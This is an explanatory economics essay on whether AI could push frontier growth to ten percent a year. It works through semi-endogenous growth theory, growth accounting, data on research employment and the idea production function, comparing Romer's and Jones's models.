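# Could AI raise economic growth to ten percent a year? What semi-endogenous growth theory requires

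## What ten percent growth would mean, and why researchers come into it

Economic growth is usually measured as the rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that record with semi-endogenous growth theory, which ties long-run growth to the number of people looking for new ideas and to how fast that number rises.

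Some AI developers expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could push it to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Most economists expect far less. In the survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist forecast total GDP growth of about 2.5 percent a year.

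### GDP per person and compounding

Total GDP can rise simply because a country has more people. GDP per person is output divided by population, so it tracks average income, which growth theory is meant to explain. Total GDP grows at roughly the growth rate of GDP per person plus that of the population. For example, if GDP per person rises by 2 percent and the population by half a percent, total GDP rises by about 2.5 percent. Here, "growth" on its own means growth in GDP per person.

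News reports mostly give total GDP, one quarter at a time. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, total GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months, which would compound to 4.3 percent over a full year. These rates vary a lot between quarters. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. A long-run growth rate is an average over decades, so one strong quarter is very weak evidence about it.

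GDP also misses much of what people care about. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that if AI-based research gave people several more decades of healthy life, that might matter more to them than its whole effect on economic growth. AI could therefore change lives a great deal without raising measured growth to ten percent.

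Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to an income that earlier years have enlarged. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate number of years income takes to double, which is about 35 years at 2 percent and about 7 at 10 percent. After 30 years, income would be 1.8 times its starting level at 2 percent growth and 17 times at 10 percent. Growth at 10 percent would multiply income by a little under 20 in 31 years, which would take 150 years at 2 percent.

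Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Someone who expects income to double in that time is expecting growth of only 4.7 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years (start = 1) | Income after 30 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
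| 10% | 7 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |

They add that growth would not jump to a new rate overnight, and a slow start would require faster growth later. Steady growth of 10 percent a year would raise income to 4.2 times its present level in 15 years. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, reaching the same level on time would require growth of about 14 percent a year for the remaining ten.

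### Frontier growth, capital and productivity

A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. Firms in the richest economies have nobody to copy, so their productivity can rise only as fast as someone invents better technology. This is called frontier growth. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, gives China and India as examples. In 1970 both were so poor and so far from the frontier that their people could add little to the ideas that raised incomes in America and Europe. Decades of rapid growth have since changed that, especially in China. The debate about AI and ten percent growth concerns frontier growth.

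The frontier is also international, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg and Singapore do not rely mainly on the inventions of their own few researchers, as Jones points out, and growth in Kenya, Japan or France does not depend mainly on that country's population growth. American incomes therefore depend on the research effort of every country that contributes new ideas, and comparing one country's researchers with its own growth can be badly misleading.

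Output per person can rise through invention, but also through giving workers more capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Capital alone has diminishing returns. One computer makes an accountant much more productive, a second helps a little, and a tenth adds almost nothing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) goes through the standard argument. As long as machines need workers to be useful, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, until growth in output per person slows to zero. Sustained growth then requires technology that makes each worker more effective.

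That argument would not hold if machines could also do the workers' part. Extra machines would then not need extra people to run them, and accumulating capital could sustain growth by itself. This is why Moll and Imas, who think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, still say that nothing in standard growth theory confines growth to single digits. Automating production is a second possible route to very fast growth. It depends on how much of the economy's work machines can take over, while the route through research depends on how quickly technology improves.

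Technology is hard to observe directly, so economists estimate how much of the growth in output comes from additional labour and capital and attribute the rest to total factor productivity (TFP). If labour and capital each grow by 1 percent and output grows by 3 percent, TFP has grown by about 2 percent. TFP is the usual proxy for the stock of ideas, but an imperfect one, because it also includes anything else that affects output. For example, TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although the stock of ideas clearly had not shrunk. Jones thinks the likely cause was misallocation, meaning that labour and capital had ended up in less productive uses.

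### Why ideas differ from machines

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them limits another's. An hour that a surgeon spends on one patient can't be spent on another. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use calculus or the design of a vaccine at once without using it up. Paul Romer made this property central to growth theory in 1990 and later received a Nobel Prize for the work.

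Jones illustrates it with office work. Giving one worker a computer makes her more productive, and doing the same for a million workers takes a million computers. A spreadsheet program, by contrast, has to be written only once for all million to use it.

As a result, production has what economists call increasing returns. A manufacturer that wants to double its output can build an identical second factory, with as many workers and machines as the first. It does not need to design the product again, because both factories can use the existing design. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and if the design also improves, output more than doubles.

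Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If a country's population doubled while its stock of computers stayed the same, each person would have half as much computing equipment, but everyone would still have the same spreadsheet program. In Jones's theory, people find ideas and ideas raise income per person, so more people searching eventually means a larger stock of ideas and a higher income for everybody.

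The chain links the level of income to the number of researchers, so it also links their growth rates. Income can keep growing in the long run only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Readers tend to resist this step because a fixed group of researchers would still discover something every year, and they don't see why growth should fade.

Suppose a group of researchers adds 10 ideas a year to a stock of 100. The stock grows by 10 percent in the first year. When it reaches 200, the same 10 ideas add 5 percent, and at 1,000 they add 1 percent. The researchers still produce as many ideas each year, but the growth rate has fallen by nine tenths. To keep the growth rate steady, the group would have to grow with the stock. If the easier discoveries come first, a group of the same size also adds fewer ideas each year, so the group must grow even faster.

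In Romer's original growth model, and in the "fully endogenous" models that descend from it, a constant number of researchers can deliver a constant percentage improvement for ever. Semi-endogenous theory drops that assumption. Research still drives growth from inside the economy, hence "endogenous", but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort expands, which for human researchers ultimately depends on population growth. Choosing between the two families of models requires evidence on whether a given percentage improvement takes more and more research.

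AI enters the theory at the first link of the chain, the search for ideas, which need not be done by humans. Jones asks what would happen if machines could replace people in that search, because a shortage of talented people is one limit on growth. Research effort then means the total input to finding ideas, measured in researchers of constant quality, whether people or machines. The number of machine researchers could in principle grow much faster than the human population, which grows slowly and may soon shrink.

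### A one-time gain, a higher growth rate and accelerating growth

"AI will raise growth" can mean three quite different things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes talking about different ones.

Faster growth from AI may mean a one-time gain, or level effect, which makes people permanently richer than they would have been but speeds up growth only while the gain is arriving. If an invention makes everyone 20 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread, it adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that most new technologies work like this and expected the same of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

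Level effects can be large and slow. Jones stresses that they can dominate growth for several decades, so a level effect could even produce ten percent growth for a time. If the trend is 2 percent growth, a level effect would have to raise income to a little over twice its trend level to produce ten percent growth for ten years, and to nearly ten times its trend level to do so for thirty.

The same distinction applies to research. Planned Obsolescence guesses that very advanced AI would increase the world's innovative effort more than a hundredfold, and suggests that this might speed up growth significantly. In semi-endogenous theory, how long the speedup lasts depends on how fast research effort grows after the jump. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) says that if research input rises once and then stops rising, the stock of ideas ends up permanently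 larger, but in the long run it grows no faster than before. A hundredfold increase could make people vastly richer, and growth could be very fast on the way there, but growth would return to its old rate if research effort then went back to growing as slowly as before.

A permanently higher growth rate is a stronger claim. It means that income grows by ten percent every year, indefinitely. The theory allows this only if research effort also grows at a permanently higher rate.

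An even stronger claim is that the yearly growth rate will keep rising. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that build robots while their designs keep improving, so their number doubles in one year and triples in the next. In some models output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a singularity, and it is best read as a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real. Milder versions look unremarkable at first. If growth ran at 2 percent for a decade and then doubled every ten years, income after 30 years would be only 3.9 times its starting level, compared with 17 times under steady growth of ten percent. The accelerating path would pull ahead during the fifth decade.

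Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years, although frontier growth per person has been constant for the last 150 years. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean that world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, which is far above ten percent. Other economists use the phrase for any growth that keeps accelerating, whatever its current rate.

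Growth could reach ten percent as a temporary surge, as a new steady rate, or on the way to something higher. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. But Jones also describes a "business as usual" future in which AI, like electricity and the internet before it, keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer. The difference between these futures depends largely on whether AI is mainly one more idea or becomes a fast-growing source of new ones. We therefore need to know how fast research effort would have to grow to sustain ten percent growth at the frontier, and whether AI could make it grow that fast for long enough.

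## Two percent growth: the record and its sources

Income per person in the United States has stayed close to a line rising at 2 percent a year since about 1870. It has been above the line in some decades and below it in others, most visibly during the Great Depression and the recovery around the Second World War, but it kept returning. Davidson points out that the pattern is much less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

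Technology changed enormously over the same period. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was just starting to experiment with electric lighting, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and city life. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's list of later inventions, which includes the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research by giving scientists better instruments, but apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

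To raise growth to ten percent a year, AI would have to do something that electricity and computers did not. Knowing where 2 percent growth came from helps us judge whether it could.

### Where the 2 percent came from

Growth accounting divides a growth rate among its causes. Jones does this for American growth since about 1950, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Capital, the stock of machines and buildings, has grown at about the same pace as output, so Jones does not count it as a separate source of growth and looks for what made both rise.

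Schooling accounts for about 0.5 percentage points of growth a year, a quarter of the total. The average American's schooling rose by a little under one year per decade during the twentieth century, and economists usually estimate that an extra year makes a worker 5 to 7 percent more productive. Another 0.2 points came from a rise in the share of the population with jobs, from about 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent later, as women entered paid work.

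Subtracting both from 2 percent leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Part of that came from putting people into jobs that suited them better, which required no new ideas. Jones gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, who graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952 but could get no private-sector job except as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 points of growth a year to this decline in misallocation. The figure is rough, partly because other economists have found that misallocation in American manufacturing got worse over time, although measurement error may explain much of their result.

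The last 1.0 point is growth in the stock of ideas. Jones attributes it to growth in research effort, which rose because there were more people and a larger share of them worked in research. To separate the two, he assumes that each percentage point of growth in research effort eventually adds a third of a point to growth in income per person. The labour force grew by about 1 percent a year, which accounts for 0.33 points. To account for the other 0.67 points, the share of people in research must have grown by about 2 percent a year.

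| Source of growth since about 1950 | Percentage points a year | What eventually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Time in school can't exceed a lifetime |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100 percent |
| Less misallocation (part of TFP) | 0.3 | Everyone is already in the most suitable job |
| Larger share of people in research (part of TFP) | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100 percent |
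| Population growth (part of TFP) | 0.3 | Nothing, as long as the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

The division between the rising research share and population growth is the least certain part of the exercise. Jones has to split 1.0 point of growth between them without knowing how fast the research share grew or how much growth each addition to research effort brings. If each point of research growth added half a point to income growth, population growth would contribute 0.5 points. If it added a fifth of a point, population growth would contribute 0.2. Official counts also leave out some research, such as much of the work of starting a new firm, and it is unclear how much German, Japanese and Chinese research to count towards American growth.

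A more recent paper, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), breaks down the same growth by which inputs improved and attributes past TFP growth mainly to better machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, so firms gained by moving work from people to machines. Their numbers are preliminary. The two accounts are compatible, because somebody has to invent the better machines, but this one gives automation a much larger part in past growth.

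### Why most of these sources must end

Every source in the table except population growth has a ceiling, and schooling is already close to it. Since the 1990s about 85 percent of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have graduated from a four-year college, and neither share has risen much. The share of people in research can keep rising and adding to growth for a long time, but not forever. These are all level effects, so in Jones's accounting only the 0.3 points from population growth would remain in the long run.

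At 0.3 percent a year, income would take more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Jones's figure is the rate at which growth would eventually settle, which could take many decades. By his estimate, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If that share kept growing by 2 percent a year, it would double every 35 years and could double several times before reaching any obvious limit.

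But the estimate assumes that the labour force keeps growing by 1 percent a year, which now looks optimistic. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrank steadily, income per person would level off.

Many potential human researchers are also untapped. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and most people there have had little chance to become inventors. On Jones's one-third assumption, if development tripled the number of researchers worldwide, everyone would eventually be about 44 percent richer. A sevenfold increase would make everyone about 91 percent richer. Jones estimates that this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Women are another large untapped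 group, since they made up only about 12 percent of American inventors in recent patent data. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year over a century.

These gains would be large compared with 0.3 percent growth and might prevent much of the slowdown, but they are far too small to bring growth near ten percent.

### Whether research effort is already slowing

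If growth depends on how fast research effort grows, slower growth in research employment should be an early sign of slower economic growth. Jones found such a slowdown in data up to 2018. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. In his model, long-run economic growth is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, so a permanent slowdown of this size would reduce it by about a third.

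Productivity growth slowed at about the same time. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. Jones suggests that slower growth in the number of researchers may be one reason.

Newer data make the slowdown in research look less certain. According to Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026), the number of researchers in the United States rose by 38.3 percent between 2013 and 2022, or about 3.7 percent a year, which is faster than before 2003. The European Union's total grew almost as fast as it had in the OECD's best years, and China's more than doubled in a decade, to 3.01 million.

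| Growth in number of researchers, percent a year | Jones, earlier period | Jones, later period | Calculated from Eurostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 (1981–2003) | 2.1 (2003–2018) | 3.7 (2013–2022) |
| OECD | 4.1 (1981–2003) | 2.8 (2003–2018) | |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2 (1991–2003) | 3.0 (2003–2018) | |
| European Union | 3.7 (1981–2002, 15 countries) | 3.1 (2002–2015, 15 countries) | about 4 (2014–2024, preliminary) |
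| Japan | 3.3 (1981–2002) | 0.5 (2002–2015) | 0.6 (2013–2023) |
| China | | | over 7 (2013–2023) |

The recent American figure may be too high. *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table of OECD data published by Germany's research ministry (BMFTR), shows the number of American researchers growing by 13 percent in the two years to 2021 and by only 1 percent in 2022. The numbers up to 2021 are OECD estimates, while the 2022 number comes from official personnel data, so some of the apparent surge could be an artefact of the method.

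The OECD (2026) reports that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024. These figures imply that the share grew by about 3.5 percent a year, but they are so heavily rounded that the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2.5 to 5 percent. Research spending has grown more slowly. According to a separate OECD (2026) release on research budgets, members' spending grew by 2.6 percent after inflation in 2024, the same as the year before. It rose by 3.4 percent in the United States and by only 0.4 percent in the European Union.

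The world total depends heavily on China. When Jones adds China and Russia to the OECD, almost all of the slowdown disappears. He was unsure how much weight to give Chinese research, because some of it went into catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. That reason for discounting it is weaker now. NCSES's *Discovery*, a report from the US government's science statistics agency, puts China's research spending in 2024 at $1,028 billion, slightly above the American total of $1,009 billion, adjusted for price differences.

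If research effort sped up again after 2013, a shortage of new researchers can't be the main reason for weak productivity growth since then. New ideas may take a long time to show up in output, or each researcher may be adding less to growth than before. In either case, the number of researchers in rich countries has grown by roughly 2 to 4 percent a year for four decades, and this has raised income per person by about 2 percent a year.

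### Whether the steady record rules out ten percent

The simplest argument against ten percent growth is that people have had good reasons to expect an acceleration before, and it did not come. American growth slumped after 1970. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s. A forecast that growth in the leading economies would double might have sounded reasonable then, because world population growth was near its peak, more people were going to university than ever, and engineers were using computers to design better computers.

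In semi-endogenous theory, growth held steady at 2 percent because research effort grew rapidly, so 2 percent is not a natural limit. American investment in research, software and creative works rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years. Without that increase, growth would probably have slowed. The record therefore shows what happens when research effort grows by a few percent a year. It can't show what would happen if research effort grew by 10 or 20 percent a year for decades, because no frontier economy has ever done that.

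This reply has some merit, but computers are a problem for it. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a dollar can buy has grown by more than 30 percent a year. Researchers use computers for a wide and growing range of work, so one input to research has grown very fast, yet economic growth did not speed up. A fast-growing research tool seems to do little for overall growth while people have to do the rest of the work.

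The record is therefore evidence against the idea that AI will raise growth to ten percent a year merely by being a very useful tool. It is much less informative about AI that could replace researchers altogether, because no earlier technology has done that.

### The longer record, in which growth sped up

Growth has been close to 2 percent only since the nineteenth century. Benjamin Jones borrows an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett to show that earlier growth must have been far slower. American income per person is now about 100 times the minimum that people need to survive. If it had always grown at 2 percent a year, it would have been at that minimum about 230 years ago, around 1790. People lived long before then, so growth must have been much closer to zero for most of history.

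Davidson's evidence that growth has accelerated over thousands of years comes from his colleague David Roodman's estimates of total world output. In these data, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Simply extending the pattern gives 30 percent growth within a few decades.

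Roodman fitted these data with a power law, a curve on which the growth rate rises with output, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings fits into 200 years. Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer developed an influential version of one economic explanation for the acceleration. Better technology let a society produce more food and other goods, so more people survived. More people had more ideas, which improved technology further. Charles Jones's theory also links people to ideas, but in Kremer's version ideas also increase the number of people, and this feedback can make growth accelerate.

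The feedback ended when birth rates fell. Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which families in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Because the theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, it is more persuasive than a curve drawn through uncertain estimates of ancient output. It also suggests that if AI systems could do the work of researchers, higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas and raise output again.

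Roodman's curve fits recent growth poorly. It is a power law that reaches infinity in 2047, so the growth rate doubles each time the number of years left halves. The rate should have doubled between 1947 and 1997, and again by 2022. Instead, world output has kept growing at about 3 percent a year. Falling birth rates can explain why the curve failed, but then the curve is a reason to expect fast growth only if AI restores the feedback that falling birth rates weakened.

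Benjamin Jones also objects to comparing ratios of growth rates, because the ratio depends heavily on the rate assumed for the distant past. If growth rose from 0.3 to 3 percent, it increased tenfold, and another tenfold increase, to 30 percent, seems to have a precedent. If it started at 0.03 percent, it increased a hundredfold, and growth of 300 percent would seem to have a precedent too. If it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. In percentage points, the increase is about 3 in each case, while going from 3 to 30 percent would add 27, an increase with no historical precedent.

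A rise to ten percent growth looks larger in percentage points than as a ratio. Raising growth in income per person from 2 to 10 percent a year would be a fivefold increase, less than the tenfold increases in Davidson's data. But it would add 8 percentage points, whereas the whole rise from near zero to the modern frontier rate added about 2.

Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less. In reply, he imagines two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One says that growth has already risen tenfold and could do so again. The other says that it has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent would be absurdly fast. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which rules out ratios based on arbitrarily low ancient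 rates.

The example shows that a sensible-sounding objection can be wrong, but Davidson picked the date knowing what came next. An economist who made the same tenfold argument in 1920 would not yet have been proved right. Davidson claims only that the ratio is a reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth out of hand, which seems about right. Growth also may not have risen gradually. Benjamin Jones mentions another view, that it stayed near zero until the nineteenth century and then jumped once, which would leave no trend to extend.

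Economists' long-range forecasts have relied mostly on the shorter record. Davidson discusses a survey in which experts expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. Each expert gave a 90 percent chance that the average would be below 5 percent. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the earlier acceleration. Davidson would also rely mainly on the shorter record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, but would give the longer record more weight for forecasts further ahead.

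### How fast an economy can put new technology to use

Growth also depends on how quickly people can put inventions to use. At 30 percent growth, income would double in less than three years, and Benjamin Jones doubts that any economy could replace its equipment that fast. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and it left little demand for stables and coach drivers. Owners of old equipment and workers with outdated skills would also have strong reasons to block such rapid change.

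Davidson answers that some large gains need little new equipment. For example, AI could provide expert medical advice, teaching or legal help to anyone with a computer. He adds that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average, so incomes could rise a hundredfold without unfamiliar products. The first example is stronger, because rich people spend much of their money on large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying those to everyone would take an enormous amount of land and construction.

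During their catch-up growth, Japan, South Korea and China all grew by around 7 percent a year for long periods, according to Harford, which is fast enough to double an economy every decade. Their companies built factories and their workers learned new trades quickly enough to sustain that growth. This makes it harder to argue that the time needed for construction and retraining would alone limit a rich country to 2 percent growth.

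Rapid growth in countries that were catching up is weak evidence that the richest economies could grow as fast. The countries catching up had decades of foreign inventions to draw on, and until they exhausted that backlog, they could grow faster than the world's research advanced. For the richest economies to sustain growth of 7 percent, technology would have to improve more than three times as fast as it has over the past 150 years.

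## How research effort sets the growth rate: the model

In semi-endogenous theory, this faster technological progress requires more research. The version in Jones leaves out capital, such as machines and buildings, and describes the economy with a few short equations. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) adds capital and schooling and reaches the same rule for long-run growth, so the short version loses little.

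### The equations

People in this economy either make goods or look for ideas. The makers of goods produce

output = A × production workers

where A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. Suppose 100 workers make 50 units each, and A then rises by 10 percent. Each worker now makes 55. Hiring another 100 workers would double total output but leave output per worker at 55, so income per person rises only when A does.

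The researchers raise A, and the equation for their work is the idea production function:

growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and the growth of A, the level of technology, is a percentage rate. The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units. Technology improves faster when more people do research, and more slowly when it is already advanced.

Finally, research effort is a fixed share of the population:

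R = s × population

If a constant 1 percent of people do research and the population grows by 1 percent a year, research effort also grows by 1 percent a year. The model describes what happens once the share of people doing research has stopped rising. Jones also works out the share that markets or an ideal planner would choose. This share affects how rich people are but not the long-run growth rate.

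The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology improves when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. But two laboratories racing to develop the same drug may make only one discovery between them, so λ is probably below 1. If λ were 0.5, the number of researchers would have to quadruple to double the rate of improvement.

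The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder to find. Suppose A doubles while research effort stays the same. If β is 1, the growth rate of A halves, as it did for the researchers who kept adding 10 ideas a year to a growing stock. If β is 2, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its old level, and if β is 0.5, it falls by about 29 percent.

Many papers write the equation for the number of new ideas per year instead of the percentage growth rate. New ideas per year then equal R^λ × A^φ, where φ (phi) is 1 − β. Past discoveries can raise φ by helping later researchers, who "stand on the shoulders" of earlier ones. But people may also find the easiest ideas first, which lowers φ. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

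If β is between 0 and 1, say 0.5, each researcher adds more to the stock of ideas than earlier researchers did, but raises it by a smaller percentage. Researchers add less than their predecessors only if β is above 1.

Jones admits that economists have little reason to think this exact equation is correct. Research may not get harder at a smooth rate. A single discovery can open up a whole field, and progress can also stall for decades. The travel time from New York to San Francisco, for example, has not fallen in decades. The equation is best read as an average over many fields and long periods.

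### From research growth to income growth

Technology improves at a steady percentage rate only if the right-hand side of the idea production function stays constant. More research effort raises it through R^λ and better technology lowers it through A^β, so R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate.

A quantity raised to a power grows at roughly that power times its own growth rate. For example, if R grows by 3 percent a year and λ is 0.5, R^λ grows by about 1.5 percent. Steady growth therefore requires

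λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

Dividing both sides by β gives the growth of A, and income per person grows at the same rate as A. The result is

long-run growth = γ × growth of R, with γ = λ/β

If λ is 1 and β is 2, then γ (gamma) is 0.5, and research effort must grow by 4 percent a year to sustain 2 percent growth.

The economy moves towards this rate by itself. Suppose technology in the same example is improving by 3 percent a year. A² then rises by about 6 percent a year while R rises by only 4 percent, so the growth rate falls until it reaches 2 percent. If technology started at 1 percent growth, R would outpace A² and growth would rise towards 2 percent. The adjustment can take decades, and it is slower when β is small.

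By the same reasoning, the long-run level of income is proportional to R^γ. If γ is one third, tripling the number of researchers multiplies income by 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, the 44 percent gain mentioned earlier.

In the general form of the model, a 1 percent rise in A raises output by σ (sigma) percent, and γ equals λσ/β. Setting σ to 1, as here, means measuring ideas by their effect on output.

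### Romer's assumption and Jones's change to it

The model descends from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), in which β is zero and λ is 1. Romer compares an engineer today with an equally educated engineer of a century ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can use everything people have learned since. Romer assumes that her productivity has risen in exact proportion to the stock of ideas, so in his version a constant number of researchers is enough to sustain steady growth.

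Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. Whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

Romer also held the population and its total skills constant, partly to keep the mathematics simple. If the number of researchers grows, the model gives very different results. The table shows how fast technology would improve if λ were 1 and growth started at 2 percent.

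| | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, constant number of researchers | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| β = 0, researchers growing by 2% a year | 2% | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| β = 1, constant number of researchers | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| β = 1, researchers growing by 2% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The second row is the problem for Romer's version. The number of researchers in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain together rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, according to Jones, while American growth stayed close to its usual rate. With β at zero and λ at 1, growth should have risen eightfold too, from 2 percent to 16 percent a year. Duplication can't explain the gap, because even if λ were only 0.5, growth should have almost tripled.

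Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used this kind of evidence to argue for changing Romer's model. In our notation, the change makes β positive, so constant growth requires research effort to keep growing. The long-run growth rate then depends on things economists usually take as given, including population growth, which is why the model is called only "semi-endogenous".

If governments permanently doubled the share of people in research, technology would improve twice as fast forever in Romer's version. In Jones's version, growth would speed up only temporarily, though technology would stay at a higher level than it would have reached without the change.

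Some economists disliked that conclusion and tried to keep Romer's lasting policy effects without the accelerating growth. In their solution, which Jones (1998) sets out in *Growth*, researchers are spread over more products as the population grows. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products. If both numbers double, each product still has 10 researchers and improves as fast as before. A larger population therefore doesn't make growth accelerate, but putting a larger share of people into research still raises the growth rate permanently.

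This works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population and β is exactly zero for each product. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, growth accelerates again. If it grows faster, each product has ever fewer researchers, and in the long run growth depends on population growth, as in the semi-endogenous model.

Jones's own theory is open to a similar complaint. Any model of steady percentage growth needs something that grows in proportion to its own size, and in the semi-endogenous model that is the population. Jones defends this choice by arguing that living things do reproduce this way. At a given birth rate, twice as many people have twice as many children. It is hard to think of an equally good reason why twice as many ideas should make researchers exactly twice as productive. The defence seems fair, but it explains only why population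 growth might be steady, not why it should stay above zero.

Romer's version would still be a good guide if β were slightly above zero. If β were 0.05 and the number of researchers stayed constant, growth would fall only from 2 percent to 1.93 percent by the time technology had doubled, which would take about 35 years. The choice between the models therefore depends on how large β is, and most estimates put it well above 0.05.

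Some economists disagree with this. According to Goldschlag and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a study by Goldschlag, Teresa Fort and others of four decades of data from American firms found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before. It also found that growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms alike. If that is right, part of what looks like a high β is something else holding growth back, and adding researchers would not remove it.

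### Better researchers instead of more of them

The model measures research effort as the number of researchers adjusted for quality, so a researcher who is twice as good counts as two. A research workforce of fixed size could therefore sustain growth if its members improved by the same percentage every year. Education is the obvious way to try to achieve this.

Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Someone with 20 years of education is then about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. But if the next generation also gets 20 years, its researchers will be no more productive than the last generation's. Raising productivity again would require even more years of education.

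In 1988 the economist Robert Lucas published a model in which quality can keep growing, because people add to their skills in proportion to the skills they already have. Jones explains that, across generations, this means that if your parents had twice the skills of mine, you would have to learn twice as much as I do in every hour of study. He knows of essentially no evidence for this, and if the effect is even slightly weaker, skills eventually level off. The assumption also implies that growth should have risen as Americans spent longer in school during the twentieth century, but it didn't rise.

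Machine researchers might escape this limit because their skills could be copied, as designs can. Romer points out that a human skill is tied to one person, who has limited years to acquire it, and that it is lost when she dies. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. A design, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and outlives its inventor.

An AI system that does research has the abilities of a skilled worker but can be copied like a design. Once a developer has improved it, every copy can have the improvement, and work on the next version can start from there. The computers that run the copies are still rival goods that someone has to build and power, but no human lifespan limits how good the software can become.

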